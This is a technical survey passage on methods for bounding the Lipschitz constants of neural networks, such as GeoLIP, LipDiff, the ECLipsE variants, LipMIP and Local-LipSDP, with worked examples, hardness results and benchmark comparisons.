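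With one hidden layer, the gradient is again a matrix A times the vector of slopes, here called y. The sum of the absolute values of its entries is the maximum of zᵀ·A·y over all vectors z of signs, each +1 or −1. Wang and colleagues also write each slope in terms of signs, as yi = (ti + 1)/2, and replace the constant 1 with one more sign τ. This doesn't alter the maximum, since reversing all the signs at once leaves the expression unchanged. The free-slope maximum is then the largest value of

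½·Σ Aji·zj·(ti + τ), summed over all i and j.

Every term contains a product of two signs, so the relaxation from signs to unit vectors works as in the Euclidean case and gives an SDP. Grothendieck's inequality, from 1956, implies that this raises the maximum by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on the size of the matrix. The constant's exact value is unknown, but it is below 1.783, so GeoLIP's bound for a network with one hidden layer and one output is less than 1.783 times the free-slope maximum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had proposed an equivalent SDP in 2018 as a heuristic, without this guarantee.

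LipSDP-Neuron's factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 is smaller because the matrix in the Euclidean problem, AᵀA, has no negative eigenvalues. An efficient algorithm probably can't improve on the factor for the maximum norm either, although the proof assumes the unique games conjecture from complexity theory.

Neither factor bounds the gap to the true constant, which can be well below the free-slope maximum. For the maximum norm, Jordan and Dimakis proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the true constant of ReLU networks within any constant factor. The guarantee also doesn't extend to deep networks, because their gradient multiplies slopes from several layers and Grothendieck's inequality covers only products of two signs. GeoLIP's multi-layer version still gives a valid upper bound, but Wang and colleagues claim no approximation factor for it.

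On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, GeoLIP gave a bound of 425. The steepest slope found at any sampled input was 307, so GeoLIP's bound is at most 1.38 times the true constant. LiPopt, which uses polynomial optimisation, gave 1,012, and the product of the layers' norms was 2,697. Wang and colleagues solved GeoLIP's SDP in two equivalent forms. Both gave the same bound, but one took 71 seconds and the other 976.

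Converting a Euclidean bound instead multiplies it by √n, where n is the number of inputs. This is valid because a change of at most 1 in every input has a Euclidean length of at most √n. For network A, the converted bound is 2√2·√2 = 4, which is the exact constant. But if the output depends on only one of the n inputs, the two constants are equal and the conversion overestimates by a factor of √n.

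The loss on trained networks lies between these extremes. For the two-layer MaxMin network with 16 units, the new constraints combined with GeoLIP's treatment of the input give a direct bound of 202.82 in the maximum norm, while converting the Euclidean bound gives 632.52. The converted bound is worse than the product bound in the maximum norm, which is 543. Across all the networks in *Novel Quadratic Constraints*, the converted bound is between 1.7 and 3.5 times as large as the direct one.

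## Running LipSDP on large networks

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and hidden neuron, and the solver must choose a multiplier for every hidden neuron, so both the matrix and the number of unknowns grow with the network. General-purpose solvers such as MOSEK use interior-point methods, which take few steps but require a lot of linear algebra in each. Xu and Sivaranjani give the amount of computation as A³ + A²·B² for a matrix with A rows and B unknowns. With n hidden layers of m neurons each, A and B are both about n·m, so the computation grows as n⁴·m⁴, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 16.

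Memory is just as limiting. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried MOSEK on a small convolutional MNIST classifier whose matrix has 4,021 rows, and the solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB.

Most of the matrix consists of zeros, however, because only neighbouring layers share a block. The faster methods all exploit this, in different ways.

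### Several small constraints instead of one

With two hidden layers, the LipSDP condition has terms that link Δx to s1 and terms that link s1 to s2. Only the term −2·s1ᵀ·T1·s1 belongs to both groups. We can divide it between them with a symmetric matrix S and impose two separate conditions:

−ρ·‖Δx‖² + 2·s1ᵀ·T1·W1·Δx − s1ᵀ·S·s1 ≤ 0 for all Δx and s1,

‖W3·s2‖² + 2·s2ᵀ·T2·(W2·s1 − s2) − s1ᵀ·(2T1 − S)·s1 ≤ 0 for all s1 and s2.

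Their sum is the original condition, so together they imply it. Conversely, if the original condition holds, both conditions hold with S = T1·W1·W1ᵀ·T1/ρ. The left-hand side of the condition on Δx and s1 is then −ρ·‖Δx − W1ᵀ·T1·s1/ρ‖², which is never positive, and the other condition is the original one evaluated at Δx = W1ᵀ·T1·s1/ρ. The split therefore loses no accuracy, though the solver has to find S as well as the multipliers.

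In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xue, Lindemann and colleagues prove this for any depth and call the result Chordal-LipSDP. The matrix can be drawn as a graph with a point for each row and a line between two points if their shared entry can be non-zero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not next to each other in the cycle. A matrix with such a pattern can always be split in this way, and each piece covers two neighbouring layers. For the largest network they tested, with 50 layers of 50 neurons, one matrix with 2,452 rows becomes a set of matrices with at most 100 rows each.

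They ran both versions in MOSEK on 50 random networks. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster on networks with more than 20 layers, but not necessarily on those with ten or fewer, where the extra unknowns and equations can add more computation than the smaller matrices save. Chordal-LipSDP doesn't help with wide networks, since each of the smaller matrices is still as large as two layers. According to Wang and colleagues, methods of this kind can't handle practical networks for CIFAR-10.

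Chordal-LipSDP also has a setting τ that couples each neuron to its τ nearest neighbours in the list of neurons. Raising τ lowered the results by a factor of ten or more, but the coupling relies on the false inequality from LipSDP-Network. In a footnote added after publication, Xue and colleagues state that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. At τ = 0 the method is equivalent to LipSDP-Neuron.

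### LipDiff: a penalty in place of the constraint

One can also drop the matrix constraint and charge for violating it. Take a network with one hidden layer and any ρ and T, and let α be the largest eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix M, or zero if M has no positive eigenvalue. Then vᵀ·M·v is at most α·(‖Δx‖² + ‖s‖²). For two actual inputs ‖s‖ ≤ ‖W1‖·‖Δx‖, and the neurons' term is non-negative as before, so

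‖W2·s‖² ≤ (ρ + α·(1 + ‖W1‖²))·‖Δx‖².

The square root of the bracket is a valid Lipschitz bound for every ρ and every set of non-negative multipliers, including those that violate the constraint. Its minimum equals the LipSDP bound. Adding α to every multiplier and increasing ρ to the value of the bracket always satisfies the constraint, so the bracket can't be smaller than LipSDP's best ρ.

LipDiff, the method of Wang and colleagues, minimises an expression of this type, with a somewhat larger weight on α. It uses subgradient steps, which are gradient steps for functions with kinks. The eigenvector for α is the direction in which the constraint fails most, and each step changes the multipliers to reduce that failure. The Lanczos algorithm approximates α and its eigenvector using only products of M with vectors, so the software can skip the zeros in M. On a CIFAR-10 network, skipping them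 cut the running time from about seven hours to 46 minutes.

Each step of LipDiff takes little computation, but coming within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, compared with log(1/ε) for an interior-point method. The following bounds are for a single output, the score of one class.

| Network | Rows in matrix | Product bound | LipSDP in MOSEK | LipDiff | LipDiff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
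| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 3 min |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 46 min |

The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, 1.3 million parameters and an accuracy of 80%. LipDiff lowers the network's bound by 58%. Certifying a prediction would require such a bound for the difference between the winning score and each other score, which means nine runs for ten classes.

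LipDiff's result depends heavily on its starting point. It begins with the multipliers that reproduce the product bound. When it began with random multipliers instead, the same number of steps on the CIFAR-10 network gave a bound of 1,732, almost 50 times the product bound.

LipDiff's result can be worse than the product bound, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it is always at least as good. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff on deep random networks with 80 neurons per layer, the result was 1.7 times the product bound for 20 layers and 156 times for 30. For one 50-layer network with 40 neurons per layer, it was 2.6 million times the product bound. A likely reason is that subgradient steps can increase the objective, and the algorithm as printed returns the last value instead of the smallest. Keeping the smallest value would guarantee a result no worse than the product bound, but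 the steps would still be ineffective on these networks.

For ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train large image classifiers, they applied LipDiff to parts of AlexNet and multiplied the resulting bounds. On the three fully connected layers, whose matrix has 17,409 rows, the bound fell from 67.77 to 22.41. On the last three convolutional layers, with 140,609 rows, it fell only from 2,887 to 2,355. The product of the two bounds fell by 73%, but it is still about 53,000, and that excludes the earlier convolutional layers.

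The AlexNet figure isn't a strict certificate. The matrix for the convolutional part was too large to compute its largest eigenvalue exactly, so the researchers used the Lanczos estimate, which approaches that eigenvalue from below. If α is too small, the bound is too small as well. The researchers computed the reported values for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from exact eigenvalues.

### ECLipsE: eliminating the layers in order

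Solving network A by hand began by removing Δx with a Schur complement. Xu and Sivaranjani continue in the same way through the network, one layer at a time. Divide the whole LipSDP condition by ρ and write Λi = Ti/ρ for the scaled multipliers of hidden layer i. Removing the layers in order gives the recursion

X0 = I,

Xi = 2Λi − Λi·Wi·X(i−1)⁻¹·Wiᵀ·Λi.

Every Xi must be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. If l is the number of hidden layers and W is the last weight matrix, the remaining condition is Xl − WᵀW/ρ ⪰ 0. The smallest ρ that satisfies it is the largest eigenvalue of W·Xl⁻¹·Wᵀ, and the Lipschitz bound is the square root of that eigenvalue. (Xu and Sivaranjani define Λ as twice the matrix used here.)

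For network A, this is the earlier hand calculation divided by ρ = 8. With Λ1 = diag(λ1, λ2), the recursion gives

X1 = diag(2·λ1 − 4·λ1², 2·λ2 − λ2²).

The earlier multipliers, 2 and 8, become λ1 = 1/4 and λ2 = 1, so X1 = diag(1/4, 1). The final eigenvalue is 1/(1/4) + 4/1 = 8, which gives the exact bound of √8 again.

The best joint choice of all the Λi would still give the LipSDP-Neuron bound. The algorithm ECLipsE reduces computation by choosing them one at a time. For layer i, it solves a small SDP to minimize the largest eigenvalue of W(i+1)·Xi⁻¹·W(i+1)ᵀ, then fixes Λi and moves to the next layer. The computation scales as about n·m⁴, so it grows only linearly with depth. With one hidden layer, the minimized eigenvalue is the final ρ, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron.

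In deeper networks the choice is greedy: it considers only the most strongly stretched direction after the next matrix, although a later layer may respond more to another direction. The network that inserts diag(4, 1) into network A shows what can go wrong. Write X1 = diag(p, q), where p can be at most 1/4 and q at most 1. ECLipsE minimises the larger of 16/p and 1/q. The best value is 64, at p = 1/4, and any q between 1/64 and 1 achieves it. But the last matrix, [1, 2], gives the second neuron twice the weight of the first, so q matters later:

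- If q = 1, the final bound is √68 ≈ 8.25, which is exact.
- If q = 1/64, the final bound is √320 ≈ 17.89, the same as the product bound.

Interior-point solvers tend to stop well inside a set of equally good solutions, so the bad case is unlikely. Xu and Sivaranjani call the loss unavoidable but minor. On the random networks for which LipSDP-Neuron finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher than LipSDP-Neuron's. ECLipsE's bound is never higher than the product bound, because at each layer it can choose multipliers that increase the eigenvalue by at most a factor of ‖W(i+1)‖².

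### Closed-form multipliers

ECLipsE-Fast avoids SDPs altogether. It uses a single multiplier per layer,

λi = 1 / (largest eigenvalue of Wi·X(i−1)⁻¹·Wiᵀ),

which makes the smallest eigenvalue of Xi as large as possible without considering the next weight matrix. In network A this gives λ1 = 1/4 for both neurons and X1 = diag(1/4, 7/16). The bound is √(4 + 64/7) ≈ 3.63, compared with 3.42 for LipSDP-Layer and 4.47 for the product bound. ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than the product bound either, and its cost grows only as n·m³.

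Xu and Sivaranjani ran these methods on a 16 GB laptop with a 15-minute time limit. The results below are for random networks with 100 neurons per layer.

| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 100 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 0.346 | not reported | 95.26 | not reported |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.276 | 789 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE | 0.276 | 36 s | 57.73 | 189 s |
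| LipSDP-Layer | 0.310 | 210 s | none | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 | 0.07 s | 74.57 | 0.19 s |

ECLipsE-Fast is about 3,000 times faster than LipSDP-Layer on the 20-layer network and gives the same bound to three digits. ECLipsE scales less well to wide layers. On 50-layer networks, it took 23 minutes with 200 neurons per layer and exceeded a 30-minute limit with 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000. With 200 neurons per layer, splitting the network into parts for LipSDP-Neuron took about as long as ECLipsE and gave a bound 1.5% higher.

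These random networks are probably an easy case. The product bound for 100 layers is only 1.65 times ECLipsE's bound, which suggests that the top directions of neighbouring layers are nearly aligned. The greedy choice may loosen the bound more in networks where these directions are not aligned. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested four trained MNIST classifiers. All the methods gave similar bounds on them, but these networks had only three layers.

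(Their tables also list CPLip bounds about half as large as LipSDP-Neuron's, which would make CPLip the tightest method on small networks. These values look wrong. With one hidden layer, CPLip is at least half the product bound, yet one entry for a two-layer network is 0.469 where the product bound is 1.020.)

Syed and Hu showed in 2025 that ECLipsE-Fast is one member of a larger family. Let Γi = Wi·X(i−1)⁻¹·Wiᵀ. The recursion can continue past layer i whenever

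Λi⁻¹ ≻ ½·Γi,

where ≻ means that the difference between the two sides is positive definite. So the task at each layer is to find a diagonal matrix that exceeds ½·Γi in this sense, and standard matrix inequalities offer several. Syed and Hu derive four rules, each with an adjustable number c:

- ECLipsE-SN sets every multiplier in the layer to c divided by the largest eigenvalue of Γi, with c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1.
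- ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own multiplier, c divided by the sum of the absolute values in that neuron's row of Γi. This works because of Gershgorin's circle theorem, which bounds eigenvalues by row sums.
- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns of Γi before adding up the rows.
- ECLipsE-Shift takes out the diagonal of ½·Γi, which a diagonal matrix can match exactly, and uses a norm bound only for the rest.

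The choice of rule affects the bound for Network A. Its Γ1 is diag(4, 1), so the row sums are 4 and 1. With c = 1, ECLipsE-GC chooses the optimal values, λ1 = 1/4 and λ2 = 1, which give the exact constant of 2.83. ECLipsE-SN can do no better than the LipSDP-Layer bound of 3.42, which it reaches at c ≈ 1.38.

No rule is always best on larger networks. The MNIST networks here are from Xu and Sivaranjani, and the random network is the 100-layer one from the table above.

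| Rule | MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | MNIST, 400 neurons per layer | Random, 100 layers of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | 18.79 | 19.92 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 17.40 | 19.04 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 18.23 | 21.38 | 67.64 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 17.71 | 19.92 | 91.33 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 17.32 | 18.92 | 74.40 |

ECLipsE-Shift improves on ECLipsE-Fast by 8% and 5% on the two MNIST networks. On the random network, ECLipsE-GC does best, closing about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE. It also runs faster than ECLipsE-Fast on 100-layer networks, since adding up rows takes less time than finding an eigenvalue. The best c varies by network: 1.3 improves ECLipsE-SN on the MNIST networks but makes it worse on the random ones. Every rule gives a valid upper bound for every permitted c, so Syed and Hu recommend trying several and keeping the smallest result.

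### Convolutions as dynamical systems

Applying LipSDP or ECLipsE to a convolutional layer would require writing out the layer's full matrix. For a layer that outputs 64 channels of 56 × 56 pixels, this matrix would have 200,704 rows, one per output. With 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels, the layer has only 36,864 weights, because it applies the same ones at every position.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, use this repetition. They describe a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the image and keeps a short memory, called the state, of the values it has passed. In one dimension, take the filter y[i] = u[i] + u[i−1], whose state is the previous input u[i−1]. The following identity holds at every position:

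4·u[i]² − y[i]² = 2·u[i]² − 2·u[i−1]² + (u[i] − u[i−1])².

We add this up over all positions, with zeros before the start of the signal. The terms 2·u[i]² and −2·u[i−1]² cancel between neighbouring positions, leaving only non-negative terms on the right. The sum of the squared outputs is therefore at most 4 times the sum of the squared inputs, so the filter's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The proof uses one small inequality however long the signal is. For a signal of fixed length, the true constant is slightly below 2, so a single bound for all lengths is slightly loose.

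An image needs two states, one for each direction of travel. Their sizes depend on the filter size and the number of channels, but not on the image size. For a 3 × 3 filter with 64 input and 64 output channels, each state has 128 entries.

Pauli and colleagues connect the layers by treating the network as a system in which layer k acts at time k. They measure the change after each layer with a weighted length, defined by a matrix Pk, and look for matrices such that no layer increases this length. If the weighted length is at most γ·‖Δx‖ after the first layer and equals the ordinary length after the last, then γ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Each constraint involves a single layer, or a few layers if one chooses to group them.

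The framework also covers strided convolutions, residual layers, average and maximum pooling, and GroupSort. It has two sources of looseness in addition to those of LipSDP, because Pauli and colleagues allow only quadratic measures of length and, for some layer types, restrict Pk further so that a solver can handle the constraints. On several architectures trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report smaller bounds than the product of spectral norms and better scaling than LipSDP.

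### From a solver's answer to a certificate

A solver satisfies the constraint only to within a tolerance, such as the 10^-6 that Xue and colleagues used, so its answer can be slightly too small. Suppose a solver returns the correct multipliers, 2 and 8, for network A, but ρ = 7.9 instead of 8. The claimed bound is then 2.811, below the true constant of 2.828.

The penalty argument behind LipDiff also corrects answers that violate the constraint. The largest eigenvalue of M at these values is α ≈ 0.0288, and 1 + ‖W1‖² = 5, so raising ρ from 7.9 to 7.9 + 5·0.0288 ≈ 8.044 gives a valid bound of √8.044 ≈ 2.836. With more hidden layers, the factor multiplying α becomes 1 + ‖W1‖² + ‖W1‖²·‖W2‖² and so on. For ten hidden layers whose weight matrices all have norm 2, it is about 1.4 million, so even a violation of 10^-6 adds 1.4 to ρ.

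The ECLipsE recursion usually gives a better repair. It keeps the solver's multipliers and replaces ρ with the smallest value that can be proved with them. In the example, Λ1 = diag(2/7.9, 8/7.9) gives a bound of 2.8287, which is 0.01% above the true constant. If some Xi is not positive definite, scaling down that layer's multipliers corrects it. ECLipsE computes its own bound this way, so errors in its small SDPs can only loosen the result. The recursion still has rounding errors, so a fully rigorous certificate would need exact arithmetic or a proven allowance for those errors, as in the certifiers of Tobler and colleagues and of Murray.

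First-order solvers save memory but converge less accurately, so solver error is a practical concern. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, MOSEK gave 7.43 and the first-order solver SCS gave 7.38. MOSEK's error is much smaller, so the SCS value is below the LipSDP optimum. LipSDP therefore doesn't prove that 7.38 is an upper bound, although it may still exceed the true Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues also found that SCS can return zero or infinity if it stops after 50 iterations. Another first-order solver, COSMO, matched MOSEK on a matrix with 10 rows but didn't converge on one with 800.

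The table compares the methods, assuming that the user has dealt with solver and rounding errors.

| Method | Guarantee | Largest network reported | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chordal-LipSDP | upper bound if τ = 0 | 50 layers of 50 neurons | none compared with LipSDP-Neuron |
| LipDiff | upper bound if the eigenvalue is exact | CIFAR-10 network with 22,529 matrix rows; AlexNet in parts, with estimated eigenvalues | about 2% on a small MNIST network; worse than the product bound on some deep networks |
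| ECLipsE | upper bound, never above the product bound | 100 layers of 160 neurons | up to about 1% compared with LipSDP-Neuron on random networks |
| ECLipsE-Fast | upper bound, never above the product bound | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons | 29% compared with ECLipsE on 100 layers of 100 neurons |
| Best of the 2025 closed-form rules | upper bound | 100 layers of 160 neurons | 17% compared with ECLipsE on the same network |
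| Convolutions as dynamical systems | upper bound | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | depends on the restrictions on Pk |

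## Exact constants and bounds for a limited region

LipSDP and its faster versions can't return less than the free-slope maximum, because they let every activation slope vary independently. To get a lower bound, a method has to use the fact that a single input determines all the slopes. Exact methods do this for every neuron, but they only work on small networks. Limiting the inputs to a small region, where many of the neurons can't switch, takes less computation.

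### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard, by reduction from maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. A well-known problem of this kind is max-cut, where the goal is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. If σi is 1 when point i is in one group and 0 when it is in the other, the number of connections between the groups is the sum of (σi − σj)² over all connected pairs i and j, which is a convex quadratic function of σ.

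A fast algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly would also solve max-cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many connections between them as possible. Let M have one row per connection, with 1 in the column of one endpoint, −1 in the column of the other and zeros elsewhere. If the entries of σ are 0 for nodes in one group and 1 for nodes in the other, ‖M·σ‖² is the number of connections between the groups. Now take the network M·ReLU(W1·x), in which neuron i receives x0 + ε·xi for some small ε > 0, and let σ mark which neurons are on. Every pattern σ occurs, because when x0 = 0 the sign of xi alone determines whether neuron i is on. The Jacobian is M·σ with the extra columns ε·M·diag(σ), and its squared norm exceeds ‖M·σ‖² by at most ε²·‖M‖². If ε is small enough to keep this excess below 1, rounding L² down gives the size of the largest cut.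 For a triangle, the largest cut is 2 and ‖M‖² = 3, so with ε = 0.1 the value of L² lies between 2 and 2.03.

Approximating the constant can be just as hard. Jordan and Dimakis show this by building a network whose Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm equals the size of a graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of points with no connections between them. The network has one input per point, and its first ReLU layer clips each input to between −1 and 1. In the second layer, neuron i is on only if input i is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1, so the neurons of two connected points can never both be on. The output divides each neuron's value by the number of inputs that neuron depends on, then adds up the results. Each neuron that is on therefore adds exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, and the contributions don't cancel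 because neurons that are on together depend on any shared input with the same sign. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this sum, so it equals the largest number of neurons that can be on together.

That size is notoriously hard to approximate. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that the logic problem 3SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of n^(1−c) for n inputs and any constant c > 0. A small change to the network gives the same result for the 1-norm. (Jordan and Dimakis describe n as the encoding size of the network. But their network has about as many weights as the graph has connections, which can be close to n², so the proof supports the factor only in terms of the number of inputs.)

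In the same construction, the free-slope maximum can be far above the true constant. If the graph has 100 points, all connected to each other, only one second-layer neuron can be on at a time, and the true constant is 1. With free slopes, all 100 can be on together, and the sum of the absolute derivatives reaches at least 98. Limiting the inputs to the cube from −1 to 1 doesn't change this, because the steepest points are all inside it.

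The exact constant is easier to compute for some restricted networks. A network is input-convex if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, as in network A. Its output is then the maximum of its linear pieces, which is a convex function, and the gradients of these pieces span a polytope with a compact description. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this description to compute the constant for the 1-norm, which is the largest absolute partial derivative, in polynomial time. For the maximum norm, the time is 2^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. One simple procedure with this running time fixes the signs of the d partial derivatives, maximises their signed sum by linear programming, and repeats this for all 2^d choices of signs. In network A, the polytope is a square with both derivatives between 0 and 2,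 so the constant is 2 for the 1-norm and 4 for the maximum norm.

For general ReLU networks, both problems are NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, according to *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026). W[1]-hardness means that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can confine the exponential growth in running time to the number of inputs, so a large network can be intractable even with few inputs.

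### LipMIP: an integer variable for every neuron

Hardness results concern the worst case, and solvers for mixed-integer programs often do much better in practice. These programs optimise a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, expresses the gradient computation as such a program to find the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network for the 1-norm or the maximum norm.

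Each neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the value q going into the neuron lies between l and u for all inputs in the region, with l < 0 < u. The constraints

(1 − a)·l ≤ q ≤ a·u

then force a = 1 when q is positive and a = 0 when it is negative. (The paper's appendix prints different inequalities, apparently by mistake, since they would exclude q = −0.5 altogether.)

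The gradient is computed backwards through the network, and at each neuron the value z arriving from the later layers is multiplied by a. A product of two variables isn't linear, but this one can be replaced by a new variable y. If z lies between l′ ≤ 0 and u′ ≥ 0, the constraints are

l′·a ≤ y ≤ u′·a and z − u′·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l′·(1 − a).

They give y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver then maximises the gradient norm over the inputs and the on/off variables together. Because the same inputs feed into all the neurons, it can't combine slopes that never occur together, and on the 100-point graph it would return 1.

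The result is exact for almost all weights. The identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is again an exception. The constraints allow both neurons to be off at x = 0, so LipMIP would return 2 instead of the correct value, 1.

If the solver stops early, it still gives a valid upper bound. Letting each variable a take any value in [0,1] also gives an upper bound and turns the problem into a linear program, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. For a classifier with several outputs, they let the solver choose the pair of classes too, so one run bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between any two scores.

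### Bound propagation for the Jacobian

LipMIP needs the ranges of q and z before it starts, and interval arithmetic provides them. If the values in one layer have centres c and half-widths r, the values going into the next have centres W·c + b and half-widths |W|·r, where |W| contains the weights' absolute values. A neuron is always on in the region if its range is entirely positive and always off if its range is entirely negative.

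The same interval arithmetic also works backwards from the last weight matrix. At each layer, one multiplies each interval by the neuron's slope, which is 0, 1 or known only to lie in [0,1], and then by the transposed weights. This gives an interval for every entry of the Jacobian, and the largest norm consistent with these intervals is a valid local bound. FastLip (Weng et al., 2018) is equivalent to this procedure.

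Intervals lose accuracy because they treat the entries of the Jacobian as independent. For the network with three ReLU neurons whose weight vectors point 120° apart, the two partial derivatives over a ball around the origin lie in [−1, 1] and [−0.866, 0.866]. These intervals allow a gradient of length 1.32, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP gives 1.06 and the product bound is 2.12.

Splitting the region can recover some of this loss. For 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), intervals give a bound of 2 on any region around zero. If we split the region at zero, each half has one neuron on and the other off, so the slope is exactly 1 in both. Branch-and-bound algorithms keep splitting the part with the largest bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) mentions 2022 work by Shi and colleagues that uses bound propagation for local constants in the maximum norm and can be combined with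 such splitting.

### How the estimates compare with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the error of other methods directly. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to distinguish the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and computed the maximum-norm constant over cubes in which each pixel may change by 0.1. They also computed it over the whole unit cube for networks with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, trained on synthetic data.

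| Method | Error, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 1,000 random inputs | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | exact | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP-Network | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Greedy SeqLip | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
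| Product bound | +213% | under 1 ms | +997% | under 1 ms |

FastLip comes within 63% of the exact value on the MNIST cubes and is more than 30,000 times faster than LipMIP. On the synthetic data it is almost five times too high, probably because far more neurons can switch when the region is the whole unit cube. CLEVER is too low on one task and too high on the other, so the direction of its error is not reliable.

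LipSDP and SeqLip both estimate the global Euclidean constant. Jordan and Dimakis multiplied these estimates by the square root of the number of inputs and compared them with a local constant in another norm, so the rows for LipSDP and SeqLip don't show how accurately the methods estimate the global constant. Jordan and Dimakis also used LipSDP-Network, the version of LipSDP that relies on a false inequality.

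The comparison is worse still for the 1-norm, where LipSDP appears to be 16,147% too high on the MNIST cubes. That figure includes a conversion factor of 28, which was unnecessary because the largest partial derivative is never greater than the Euclidean length of the gradient. Without the factor, the excess would be about 480%.

LipMIP's running times on the MNIST cubes vary widely, with a mean of 69 seconds and a standard deviation of 70. At that mean, computing a local constant for each of 10,000 test images would take eight days, for a network with only 60 hidden neurons. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect the method to scale to large image classifiers, and see it mainly as a reference for faster methods.

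### Local-LipSDP: narrower slope ranges

Restricting the region also tightens the LipSDP bound, as Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) show in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*. Their method, Local-LipSDP, first bounds each neuron's input, then replaces the general slope range [α, β] with the slopes that can occur within those bounds.

For a ReLU that can't switch, the slope range shrinks to a single value. If the neuron is always on, α and β are both 1, and its inequality becomes (s − a)² ≤ 0, so s = a. If it is always off, both are 0, and the inequality becomes s² ≤ 0, so s = 0. These are equations, so their multipliers can have either sign. Neurons that can still switch keep the slope range [0,1]. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the slope range narrows somewhat even when the neuron's input range is wide, because the slope can't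 fall all the way to zero.

In network A, the local bound of 2 around the input (1, −1) holds for any radius below 1. In a larger ball, both neurons can switch, so the bound rises to the global value of 2.83.

The local constant is valid only inside its ball. At the input (1, −0.1), f = 2, and the local constant within a ball of radius 0.05 is again 2. If the decision is "f below 4", dividing the margin of 2 by this constant gives an apparent safe distance of 1. But f reaches 4 at (1.55, 0.45), which is only 0.78 away, because the second neuron turns on along the way. The local bound certifies a distance of only 0.05, so the global constant is more useful here, since it certifies 0.71.

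Hashemi and colleagues choose the region's size by bisection. Enlarging the region never lowers the local bound, so the product of the size and the bound increases with the size. Bisection finds the size at which this product equals the distance between the score vector and the nearest tie.

They tested this on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons that they had trained for robustness with Wong and Kolter's method. For one image of the digit 1, the distance to the nearest tie was 11.14. Their region was a cube in which each of the 784 pixels can change by at most ε, so the largest Euclidean change is 28·ε.

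| Bound used | Lipschitz bound | Certified change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.38 | 0.0277 |
| Local | 6.75 | 0.0589 |

The global bound certifies a change 53% smaller than the local one does. However, the global bound protects against every perturbation with a Euclidean length below 11.14/14.38 = 0.775, including one that changes a single pixel by 0.7. That perturbation leaves the cube, so the local bound doesn't apply to it.

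The fixed neurons differ from image to image, so each image needs new ranges and a new semidefinite program, unless its region lies inside an earlier image's region.

The same program can prove that a feedback loop is stable near its resting point, where a global bound might fail. Hashemi and colleagues tried this on a small network that imitates an optimal controller. The largest box in which they could prove stability extends 0.669 in each direction, but the controller has to handle states up to 5.

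### ECLipsE-Gen-Local: finding the ranges along the way

Local-LipSDP computes the ranges by a separate method, then solves one large semidefinite program for each region. Xu and Sivaranjani combine the two steps by extending their layer-by-layer ECLipsE recursion, which already contains a Lipschitz bound for the network up to each layer. The square roots of the diagonal entries of Γi = Wi·X(i−1)⁻¹·Wiᵀ bound how fast the value going into each neuron of layer i can change with the network's input.

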